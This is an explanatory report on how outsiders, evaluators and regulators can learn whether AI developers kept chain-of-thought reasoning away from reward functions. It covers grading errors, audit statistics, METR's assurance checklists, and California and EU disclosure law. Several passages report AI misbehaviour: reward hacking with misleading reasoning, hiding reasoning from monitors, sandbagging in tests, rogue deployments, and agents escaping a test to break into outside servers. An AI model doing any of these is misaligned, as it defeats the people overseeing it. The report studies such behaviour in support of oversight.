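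How convincing the post is depends on how far the reader trusts OpenAI. Redwood thought it looked very reasonable if the missing details were favourable, and somewhat worse if one ignored every claim made without evidence. Redwood considered the post "absolutely not convincing" for a reader who suspected OpenAI of selecting evidence to reassure people.

### Other ways to lose the evidence

Redwood also warned against focusing too much on this one mistake, because a developer can keep the reasoning out of every reward and still end up with reasoning that is hard to monitor. Companies often start a new model's training on transcripts from older ones, so a habit of leaving things out of the reasoning can pass from one generation to the next. Anthropic acknowledges this for Mythos Preview, which descends from models that had some incentive to minimise harmful content in their reasoning. Training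 on the final answers can also affect the reasoning. A model that learns to sound harmless in its answers may start to think in the same style if it doesn't distinguish sharply between answering and thinking. Greenblatt suspects that this effect has changed Claude's reasoning more than the accidents did.

Ordinary technical settings may also affect how far a model's reasoning can be trusted. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute, compared two RL runs in which models learned to hack their rewards despite instructions not to. One model was trained with a KL penalty, which is commonly used to discourage a model from drifting far from its starting point, and its reasoning was misleading about what it was doing. The model trained without the penalty also hacked, but its reasoning matched its behaviour. Two runs are very little evidence, but if the result holds up, a researcher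 would need to know about the KL penalty as well as the reward function to predict how trustworthy the reasoning is.

GPT-6 Astra may be an example of such a loss, since its monitorability fell even though OpenAI was fairly confident that it hadn't significantly graded the reasoning. Either something else caused the drop or the grading had more effect than OpenAI believed, and it is unclear from the card which is true. The blog post *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* suggests that OpenAI is downplaying the size of the loss.

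### How many episodes would someone have to read?

Redwood Research argued that Anthropic could have found its larger error by looking at 100 random examples of exactly what the reward functions received. The arithmetic supports this. If a share *p* of episodes has the error, one random episode misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent episodes all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the error at least once is therefore

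1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance of seeing it, *n* must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), or roughly 3/*p* when *p* is small.

| Error | Share of episodes | Chance of seeing it in 100 | Episodes needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger Anthropic error, Mythos Preview | 8% | Over 99.9% | 36 |
| OpenAI error, GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
| Smaller Anthropic error, Opus 4.6 | 0.01% at most | 1% at most | About 30,000 or more |

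Someone reading for a morning would almost certainly have found the first of these errors, and probably OpenAI's too. Finding the smaller Anthropic error would have taken an automated search or a lot of luck.

The formula assumes that the reviewer recognises the error on sight. Redwood noted that someone would first have to tell the reviewer that the reward function wasn't supposed to see the reasoning, which might not happen at a company that had already had miscommunications on the subject. If an uninformed reviewer noticed exposed reasoning only one time in ten, the chance of catching the error that affected 8% of episodes in a review of 100 would fall to about 55%.

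It also assumes that the reviewer samples evenly from all of training, and a targeted sample can do much better. If the smaller error had occurred only in the last 1% of episodes, up to 1% of those episodes would have had it, and sampling about 300 of them would have given a 95% chance of finding it. Redwood suggested concentrating some audits on such influential parts of training.

Testing each environment may work better than reading, because the fault lies in the code of particular environments. A developer can run Redwood's changed-reasoning test on each one before using it. Another commenter pointed out that software companies routinely run automated checks of this kind before a serious deployment. Redwood estimated that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 should have taken one person a few hours, and that building a reasonably reliable process for catching faulty environments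 would have taken a couple of person-weeks. These are guesses by people who haven't seen Anthropic's systems, but OpenAI did build an automated scanner, and it worked on old training runs.

### Policy and practice

According to their public statements in March 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both kept the chain of thought away from the reward function, but some of each company's recent models had been trained in ways that broke this rule. Neither company seems to have been lying. Some staff had set the policy, others had built environments or graders that didn't follow it, and for some time nobody checked. A stated policy is good evidence of what a company intends, but much weaker evidence of what happened in a training run with many environments.

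Both companies did use the method, on about 92% of Mythos Preview's RL episodes and 98.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's. Such coverage would be excellent for many methods, but the benefit of hiding the reasoning may not be proportional to coverage. A hospital that gives 92% of eligible patients the right drug achieves 92% of the possible benefit, whereas a model that learns to censor itself in office tasks might also do so everywhere else. Nobody has established how much exposure is too much, so even an exact coverage figure doesn't show how well the method protected the model.

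Outsiders contributed to these discoveries only when a company gave them access. METR's questions led Anthropic to re-examine Opus 4, but METR was working under a nondisclosure agreement and couldn't publish the answers it got. Redwood, which had read OpenAI's models closely, praised the company for avoiding the error. About a month later, OpenAI announced that it had made the error. The shares of affected episodes, the names of the models and the types of environment are public because Anthropic and OpenAI chose to publish them, despite some damage to their reputations.

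This also makes it hard to compare these two companies with the rest of the field. OpenAI found its error by scanning old training runs, and a developer that has never done so would have nothing to report.

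## What outsiders can infer without the developer's help

Researchers outside a company can test its models, read its technical reports and listen to people who have worked there, but they cannot inspect its old training runs. Each source has produced some solid findings about training, though a model's behaviour, the easiest evidence to collect, is usually the least informative.

### Why behaviour is a poor guide to training

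Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, publishes nearly everything it uses to build its Olmo language models, so its records show how wrong a guess based on a model's behaviour can be. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports safety scores for two versions of a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model: 68.8 for the first and 83.6 for its successor, Olmo 3.1. To produce the second version, the team continued the same reinforcement learning run from 750 steps to 2,300, on the same prompts. These cover mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no separate safety category. Someone who had only the two models would probably guess, wrongly, that Ai2 had added safety training in between. Qwen 3 VL 32B, which another developer trained with its own recipe, scored 82.7 on the same tests, close to Olmo 3.1.

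A developer can also use a method that leaves no visible trace. *Deep Ignorance* found that filtering pretraining data sharply cut models' knowledge of biological threats, but filtering doesn't always work so well. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* tested four families of methods for finding the fine-tuning examples most responsible for certain broad behaviours, including one in which Gemini 3 Flash read every document. Removing the chosen examples and retraining an Olmo model often worked worse than removing examples at random. An outsider who tested the retrained model for the expected change could easily have concluded that nobody had filtered the data.

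Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows how little a test result is worth in these conditions. Suppose a researcher thinks it 50% likely that a developer used some method *M*. A model passes a certain safety test 90% of the time with the method and 70% of the time without it. If the model passes, then

P(*M* | pass) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.80 ≈ 56%.

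The pass has raised the estimate by only six points. A fail would lower it to 25%, a bigger change, but the researcher should expect a fail only 20% of the time.

More tests help if their results are independent, in which case twelve passes in a row would raise the estimate to about 95%. But a model that refuses one dangerous request will probably refuse similar ones for the same reason, whatever that reason is, so twelve similar tests may provide little more evidence than one.

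The 70% is also hard to establish. To measure it, the researcher would need comparable models that definitely did not have the method, and developers rarely identify any. The answer depends heavily on this number:

| Pass rate without the method | Estimate after a pass |
|---|---|
| 90% | 50% |
| 70% | 56% |
| 30% | 75% |
| 1% | 99% |

Models often behave well whether or not their developer used a particular safety method, so most safety tests fall in the top half of the table. To reach the bottom row, an outsider needs evidence that would almost never appear unless the developer had used the method.

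### The document inside Claude Opus 4.5

In late 2025, Richard Weiss was extracting Claude Opus 4.5's system prompt on the day of the model's release when a section labelled "soul_overview" appeared. The whole document he recovered was about 14,000 tokens long. *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (Willison, 2025) reports that Weiss regenerated the response ten times and the only difference was one dropped parenthetical. Models often invent parts of their system prompts, but a model is very unlikely to invent the same passage ten times.

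The repetition was good evidence that the text already existed somewhere, but it didn't establish how Anthropic had used it. The text might have been in hidden instructions, or in a leaked file that ended up in the pretraining data. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, saw the story early but didn't report it until Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed it. She wrote that Anthropic had trained Claude on the document, "including in SL", meaning supervised learning. Outsiders could not have identified that training stage from the recovered text alone.

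Anthropic published its full constitution in January 2026. *Claude’s new constitution* (Willison, 2026) reports that it is over 35,000 tokens long. The difference in length doesn't mean that Weiss missed more than half of the document, because Askell had said that Anthropic was still revising it. Anthropic says that it uses the constitution at several stages of training, and that Claude uses it to write training data, such as conversations and rankings of possible responses. It also says that the constitution is for its mainline models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it. A text recovered from one Claude model is therefore weak evidence about Anthropic's more specialised ones.

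Failing to recover a text is much weaker evidence than recovering one. Weiss could not get Claude Opus 4, released six months before Opus 4.5, to reproduce the document. This is only weak evidence that Opus 4 wasn't trained on that particular document. Anthropic may still have trained it on other written principles, since the company has used Constitutional AI on Claude models since 2023. Suppose outsiders manage to recover a training document 20% of the time when there is one, and never when there isn't. If they initially think there is a 50% chance that a document exists, recovering it would make them certain, but failing to recover it would lower their estimate only to 44%.

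### Technical reports from open-weight developers

Companies that release their models' weights often also publish fairly detailed accounts of training. One survey of such accounts covered six models and looked for anything that could have put pressure on the chain of thought. The table shows its findings on whether a reward model could read the reasoning during RL.

| Model | Could a reward model read the reasoning? |
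|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes, when scoring harmlessness; when scoring helpfulness it read only the answer |
| MiniMax-M1 | Yes, and the training pressure was heavy |
| Qwen3 | Unclear |
| GLM-4.5 | Unclear |
| Llama Nemotron | Unclear |
| Kimi K2 | Unclear |

The safety method requires developers to hide a model's reasoning from reward models, and DeepSeek and MiniMax openly described doing the opposite. They are two clear negatives among the six models, whereas the documents for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos Preview contained none in twelve entries. Whether the developers of the other four models used the method is unknown, so the share of the six that were trained with it is between 0% and 67%.

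The report on Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, is long but leaves open which safety methods the company used. Alibaba began post-training with supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces, after removing those that contained guesswork, were incomprehensible or contradicted their own final answer. It then used RL on problems with checkable answers, taught the model to respond with or without reasoning, and finished with RL on about 20 kinds of general task, including preference alignment (training towards answers that people prefer).

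The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) states that the final training stage improved the model's general abilities with and without reasoning, but that scores on hard mathematics and coding tests, with reasoning turned on, fell after the last two stages. The late training therefore affected how the model performs when it reasons. But RL can change the reasoning even if the reward depends only on the answer, so outsiders can't tell from these results whether a reward model read the chain of thought.

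The survey assumed that Alibaba trained on the reasoning, because anyone can run the model and Alibaba has to follow strict Chinese rules on content. The motive is plausible, since users of an open-weight model can read its reasoning as well as its answers. Still, Alibaba might have considered the filtered traces from the first stage sufficient, or relied on the effect that training the answers has on the reasoning.

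Outsiders sometimes have to guess even the order of the training stages. In *Cam's Shortform*, a thread of forum notes, Cam worried that developers were applying preference training after a model had learned to reason, which might teach it to obscure its reasoning. The reports on Qwen3 and Kimi K2 gave this order explicitly, but for GLM-4.5 Cam had to infer it from the order of the report's sections. Zhipu, GLM-4.5's developer, also trained three separate expert models and combined them into one, so there may not have been a single order.

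Similar capabilities don't imply similar safety methods. The survey suggested that open-weight reports could help outsiders infer frontier practice, because the best open-weight models were close behind the closed ones. But DeepSeek and MiniMax let reward models read the reasoning, while OpenAI and, later, Anthropic set out to prevent this, so predictions based on the first two companies would have been wrong for both of the others.

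### Accounts from staff

Askell's confirmation is about as good as staff evidence gets. She had worked on the document herself, wrote under her own name about a specific text, and described something her employer later published. Few accounts have all these advantages. For example, current and former OpenAI staff disagreed about how much of the company's safety research goes unpublished, and even an agreed answer would not have revealed which methods went into any particular model.

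Staff may also know the answer but not be free to explain how they know it. When Redwood Research raised the possibility that OpenAI's faulty grader had penalised mentions of power-seeking goals, OpenAI staff replied that they thought this unlikely but could not share their reasons. Their opinion deserves some weight because they can see the data, but outsiders cannot judge how much.

Even a well-informed employee may know the company's policy better than its training runs, as the grading errors at OpenAI and Anthropic showed.

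### Pipelines that anyone can inspect

Outsiders rarely have to guess how Olmo 3 was trained, because Ai2 released the training data, code, logs and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) along with the finished models. The Olmo 3 paper lists three datasets used for safety training and the number of prompts from each. Readers can use these numbers to calculate the share of each post-training stage that went to safety.

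| Stage of Olmo 3 Think | Prompts from safety datasets | All prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, 32B model | 86,224 | 2,253,916 | 3.8% |
| Preference training | 11,881 | 200,000 | 5.9% |
| RL | No safety category | 104,869 | – |

These figures give the share of training by method, which the Astra and Mythos Preview documents gave for only one method. They are percentages of prompts, so the share of text could be different.

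Readers can also tell whether preference training acted on Olmo 3's chain of thought, which the survey could not determine for Qwen3. To build the preference data, Ettinger and colleagues had a large Qwen3 model and a much smaller one respond to the same prompts, both with reasoning, and trained Olmo to prefer the larger model's response, so preference training did act on the chain of thought. The team also disclosed that it left out the KL penalty, the setting that Golechha and colleagues suspected of making reasoning less trustworthy. Readers who are unsure what the judge model sees during RL can check the code.

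Even this pipeline depends on a model, DeepSeek-R1, whose training data nobody outside DeepSeek can inspect. Ai2 used R1 to write the reasoning and answers for its safety prompts, and it can publish that text. But DeepSeek had trained R1 with a harmlessness reward that had access to R1's reasoning, and Olmo may have inherited some of the effects.

Access to the pipeline also lets outsiders test what caused a behaviour. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *In-the-Wild Model Organisms*, studied OLMo 2, the previous generation. They compared the model's activations on test prompts with its activations on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and ranked the pairs by similarity. This led them to the training examples behind a harmful behaviour they call distractor-triggered compliance. They then retrained the model on modified data to check that those examples caused the behaviour.

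The interpretability company Goodfire did something similar with Olmo 3, as Ai2 (2026) describes. Preference training had improved the model's general abilities but had also made it more willing to fulfil harmful requests, for instance when the user presented them as fiction. Goodfire traced part of the problem to examples in which the preferred response encouraged the model to comply and the rejected one discouraged it. It also found a change that safety teams would be unlikely to test for: the training had made Olmo more willing to write fan fiction about characters whose flatulence kills the fish in a pond. Such tracing isn't dependable yet, as the filtering experiments that often did worse than chance included variants of Goodfire's approach.

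A claim that a model is "fully open" needs checking. In September 2026 MBZUAI (2026), a university in Abu Dhabi, launched six K2 Horizon models of up to 375 billion parameters and described them as the largest fully open release in history. Marchandon reported for Reuters that the release included training data, code and intermediate checkpoints. But according to the model page for the largest version, *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8*, only the final checkpoint had been released, and the rest would follow. Until it does, outsiders know little more about how that model was trained than they would about an ordinary open-weight model.

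### From open models to closed ones

Open pipelines could supply the number missing from the Bayesian example. A researcher could train an Olmo model with and without a safety method and count how often each version passes a test. Olmicro, a suite that Ai2 released in November 2026, suits such comparisons. Its five models share an architecture and a training recipe, but the largest has 2.7 billion parameters, so a pass rate measured on it might be badly wrong for a frontier model.

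Olmo 3's training also lacks some of the stages in which frontier developers have had problems. Anthropic's larger chain-of-thought error occurred mainly in computer-use and office environments, which Olmo's RL data doesn't include. Olmo's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days to train on up to 1,024 chips, at an estimated cost of $2.75 million. Goodfire relied on Olmo's preference data and intermediate checkpoints. People outside Anthropic and OpenAI don't have the equivalents for Claude or GPT, so they can't trace those models' behaviour in the same way.

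Outsiders can be confident that Anthropic trained Opus 4.5 on a written account of its character, and that DeepSeek let a reward model read R1's reasoning. Each finding covers one method in one model and depends on something the developer wrote. Showing that a company did not use a method is much harder, because it requires a nearly complete record of what the company did, and no frontier developer publishes one. Inoculation prompting is especially hard to rule out, since the developer removes the prompts before anyone uses the model. How much of a model's training used a given method is harder still to infer. Askell confirmed that Anthropic used the document in supervised learning, but it could have shaped 1% of the supervised examples or most of them.

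## What evaluators and regulators are shown

Some outsiders see part of that record. Developers give a few evaluators internal documents, unreleased models and written answers to questions, and governments have begun to require reports. The people who receive this material learn much more about training than anyone can infer from a finished model, but they usually have to keep most of it confidential.

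METR has worked with several frontier developers, and its questions led Anthropic to re-examine the training of Claude Opus 4. It usually publishes the terms of its access with its findings, so readers can tell roughly how much it was free to say.

### The assurance checklist

A test result can mean different things depending on how the developer trained the model. A model might fail a dangerous task because it lacks the skill, or because it has learned to underperform in tests. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, it could not inspect the training, so it wrote down the assumptions its evaluation relied on and asked OpenAI to confirm them. OpenAI's answers to this "assurance checklist" increased METR's confidence that its results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025).

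Readers of the published evaluation saw less than METR did. Sato, a METR staff member, explained in a forum comment that METR had redacted the checklist's specific wording, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had given OpenAI. Sato added that none of this affected METR's conclusions.

That October METR published in full a similar checklist that it had sent to Anthropic about Claude Opus 4. Besides the two assumptions about pressure on the chain of thought, METR asked Anthropic to confirm, among other things, that:

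- no training had silently reduced a capability relevant to Anthropic's safety thresholds;
- the reasoning METR could read was the raw text, not a summary;
- the model did not do especially large amounts of computation between one visible token and the next;
- nobody had seen the model play dumb in tests at any point in training, and Anthropic had run monitoring that should have noticed;
- Anthropic knew of nothing else that researchers would consider essential and that it had not shared.

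Several of these concern training, but in each case METR wanted to rule out something that would make its evidence unreliable. It did not ask whether Anthropic had filtered hazardous text out of the pretraining data, used inoculation prompts or trained on written principles. It had little reason to ask, because it was assessing whether particular models were dangerous, and for that purpose an assurance that the tests were sound was more useful than a full list of the company's safety measures.

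For each assumption, METR asked whether Anthropic could confirm it and wanted a brief explanation. The same format would suit questions about safety methods.

### Checking the answers

METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report with access to an unredacted draft, an internal team's critique and sample data from earlier alignment tests. After reading the answers to the checklist, METR asked for more detail in five areas: the accuracy of Anthropic's monitors, a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early snapshots, the growth in computing power between models, pressure on the chain of thought, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

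The question about the chain of thought exposed the miscommunication inside Anthropic, but METR did not find the problem itself and probably couldn't have with the access it had. Follow-up questions like this work well for catching careless mistakes, but they would work less well against a company that knew the true answer and wanted to hide it.

METR tried to guard against that by asking to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic advertised for volunteers on its internal Slack, and METR could also contact other employees privately. By the time METR published, it had interviewed only one person, whose account was broadly consistent with the checklist.

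A single interview is a weak check. If one in five of the relevant employees knew that an answer was false, one interview would have a 20% chance of reaching one of them, and ten would have an 89% chance. Interviews wouldn't help if nobody at the company had noticed the mistake. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, which takes less work than interviews and gives anyone who knows an answer is wrong a chance to object.

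METR could not check some claims at all. For example, it had to trust Anthropic's estimate of the increase in effective computing power from earlier models to Opus 4.

Under its nondisclosure agreement, METR could publish its questions but not Anthropic's answers. Anthropic reviewed the text before publication and made no changes. METR also assessed Anthropic's redactions to its own report. The redactions covered how Anthropic filters training data, how it trains its models, how the models differ between generations, and the status of its internal research. METR thought publishing these details would bring marginal benefits or even do harm, and accepted the redactions.

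That may well be right for a reader who wants to know whether Opus 4 will sabotage anything, but the passages on data filtering and training are probably the most useful in the report for a researcher who wants to count safety methods. METR weighed the redactions against the question it had been asked, which did not cover how widely safety methods are used.

Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 led to a similar exercise in early 2026. METR received five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions, and METR published its review on 12 March (METR, 2026). In April, Anthropic disclosed the larger of the two errors that had exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning to reward code. If Anthropic had not found this error by March, even an honest answer to a direct question about it would have been wrong.

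### Four companies in one report

METR's next project covered companies instead of single models. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. The report examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one but could not make it very hard to shut down.

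Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could release, and METR left the rest out of the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it, which was an improvement on some earlier agreements.

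The report was mainly about agents' behaviour and the safeguards around them, but METR also received some information about how the models were built. From details of their architecture, it concluded that each company's most capable model could not do long serial reasoning without writing it down. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies also stated that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible.

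Because this statement includes the word "intentionally", Anthropic and OpenAI could both make it truthfully despite their accidents with reward code. It is more informative about Google and Meta, which had published less on the subject, but it doesn't establish that they kept the reasoning hidden from the reward function. A company might never reward legibility and still let a reward model read the reasoning while scoring harmlessness, as DeepSeek did with R1. If we accept what OpenAI and Anthropic have said about their own practice and count Google and Meta as unknown, uptake of this method among the four is between 50% and 100%. Treating METR's statement as confirmation for all four would give 100%.

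METR acknowledged that any company could have left silently at any point before approving the release of its information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then withdrew. METR also said that it noted redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies.

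It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies on safety. This probably made it easier to include four competitors in one report, but a study of which companies use which safety methods consists largely of such comparisons.

### Closer access and more redactions

Later arrangements gave METR different amounts of access and freedom, sometimes within a few weeks of each other. For METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied updated answers to the main claims in the Frontier Risk Report questionnaire. METR (2026) credited OpenAI with not training against the chain of thought, a month after OpenAI had announced that some of its graders had accidentally been able to read the chain of thought. METR presumably meant OpenAI's policy, since it added that nobody without deep access to internal systems can establish whether a model has merely learned to evade monitoring.

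OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve that evaluation. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked under even tighter limits. They had only Anthropic's internal risk report from August, and Anthropic could veto publication altogether, but it did not do so and redacted nothing.

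The companion review two weeks later had better terms. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether any findings depended on the missing material. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low. But it publicly disagreed with the company by finding it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

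METR staff spent 12 August to 29 October on a high-access assessment at Anthropic, where they saw measurements from pretraining and RL, figures on computing power and forecasts for future models. In its account of the work, reposted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted a large part of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. METR concluded that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

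The closer an evaluator gets to the training pipeline, the more of what it learns is commercially valuable, and the smaller the share it can publish. A reader may have good reason to trust METR's overall verdict on risk but still learn almost nothing about which safety methods the developer used.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees would have access similar to that of its own risk staff. They got company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes the limits. Anthropic staff may talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions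 in narrow, predefined categories. METR may state publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

Anthropic says a good evaluator needs access that includes information about how its models were trained. For now, only METR has this level of access. Groups at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

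Even within the evaluator METR, only the researchers directly involved have access to the most sensitive information, such as which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they use codenames (METR, 2026). Researchers at other organisations therefore can't rely on asking a friend at METR which methods a company uses.

### Access by consent

No law required Anthropic or OpenAI to give METR access, and a company can later narrow the access it grants. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the companies still have a lot of control over what outsiders can see, which risks they investigate and what the public learns. It also reports that Anthropic pays one of its evaluators, Accenture, a consultancy with which it already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have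 no other significant business with the companies they assess.

The dispute over three dismissals at OpenAI showed how much this access also depends on individual employees. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine internal records of the incident, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI safety researcher, was METR's main technical contact. Around the start of October OpenAI dismissed him and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

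Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR. In his post, which The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces, he said that talking to METR was his job and that the company gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believed OpenAI had really fired him because he had spent months warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that he feared OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to end its relationship with METR.

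OpenAI rejected this account. It said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. The three had written a letter urging OpenAI to keep working with outside evaluators, and the company endorsed the letter's recommendations.

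OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Either way, OpenAI employees now have more reason to ask a lawyer before answering METR's questions about training. The three researchers wrote that communications about their dismissal had already made former colleagues afraid to speak freely.

The break with METR that Balesni feared did not happen. On 22 October, according to its *Updates*, METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, which a METR employee had carried out with someone from Redwood. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

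Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that two of these agreements give outsiders unusually direct access to training. METR can sample checkpoints, training episodes and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest RL run so far. If the samples include what the graders received, a few hundred random episodes would probably be enough to find an error as common as the one in GPT-5.4 Thinking. However, METR's task is to look for misaligned behaviour in that run, not to list the safety methods OpenAI used.

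Apollo will examine the claim that training did not give models an incentive to work against their developers. OpenAI will show Apollo relevant training data and records of training interventions, which may well identify some safety methods. If Apollo's only source for something is a conversation with an employee, it can publish the information only if OpenAI formally attests that it is true. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

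Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The four assessors have no access to Slack and can talk only to certain people, and none of them has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. All three dismissed researchers consider the terms a retreat from Altman's promise. Balesni said that in his last week at OpenAI he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, and he asked why they had to after such a public commitment.

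### What the laws require

Laws in California and the European Union require some disclosure whether or not a developer wants to cooperate. The documents go to different readers:

| Document | Reader | Content on safety training |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 framework | Public | General approach to applying safety measures |
| SB 53 transparency report | Public | Summary of steps taken under the framework |
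| SB 53 summaries on internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | Assessments of catastrophic risk, not a list of methods |
| EU technical documentation | AI Office, on request | Training techniques, data filtering, alignment and fine-tuning |
| Model report under the EU Code of Practice | AI Office | Safety measures and intended behaviour |
| Summary of that model report | Public, where necessary | High-level description of safety measures |
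| EU summary of training content | Public | Sources of data and measures against illegal content |

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that under the law the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence because they know most about the technology, while public bodies check their claims.

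Each of these developers must publish a framework that explains how it sets danger thresholds, applies measures to reduce catastrophic risk, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of using its models internally. A developer can meet the risk-reduction requirement by explaining how it decides which measures a model needs, without listing the methods it used on any particular model.

When the developer releases a model, it must also publish a transparency report with basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses, and summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk. It can include this information in a system card. The report must also summarise other steps the developer took to follow its framework, which is the closest the law comes to requiring disclosure of safety methods. If the developer commits in its framework to filtering out texts on making pathogens, the report should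 cover that step. But the developer writes the framework, so it largely decides what it must later report.

California receives separate summaries of the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These are exempt from the state's public records law, so researchers can't request them. They also don't cover how the developer trained its models. The act doesn't require an audit or give the Office of Emergency Services a right to inspect training runs.

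SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A company that publicly claimed to have used a safety method when it knew it had not could be breaking the law. But the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which would probably cover honest mistakes like those about the chain of thought.

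The act also protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a substantial danger or a violation to the attorney general, to federal authorities, or to certain people inside the company. That list does not include outside evaluators such as METR.

New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California normally allows 15 days. Unlike California's law, the Illinois law requires independent audits of compliance. From January 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission these audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). An auditor who checks a company against its own framework may still have nothing to report about a method the framework doesn't mention.

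### What goes to the EU's AI Office

The EU AI Act requires much more information about training. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them, and hand it over on request. Annex XI of the act lists the contents, including the training techniques, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the model is meant to optimise for, and how the developer cleaned and filtered its data. For the most capable models, which the act classes as posing systemic risk, the developer must also describe model adaptations, "including alignment and fine-tuning", where applicable.

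A developer could hardly respond fully to Annex XI without describing many of its safety methods. But the annex has no list of methods to mark yes or no, and a developer could describe "alignment" in anything from a sentence about good values to a detailed account of every RL environment.

The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the act, is more specific. Developers that sign its chapter on safety and security send the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, describing how they developed the model and what safety measures they applied. The Code's examples of these measures include filtering training data, fine-tuning a model to refuse certain requests, and techniques for making the chain of thought transparent. Signatories must also describe the principles they intend the model to follow. The Code touches on three of the six safety methods, though a developer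 could describe its written principles without explaining how it trained the model on them. The Code doesn't name inoculation prompting. A company that used this method to reduce a systemic risk should report it, but might consider it an ordinary part of training.

Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign the Code must still obey the act, but they have to show compliance in some other way.

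On paper, the AI Office can also check the answers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to source code. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for incorrect or misleading answers. METR had none of these powers when Anthropic told it that the pressure on Opus 4's reasoning was negligible.

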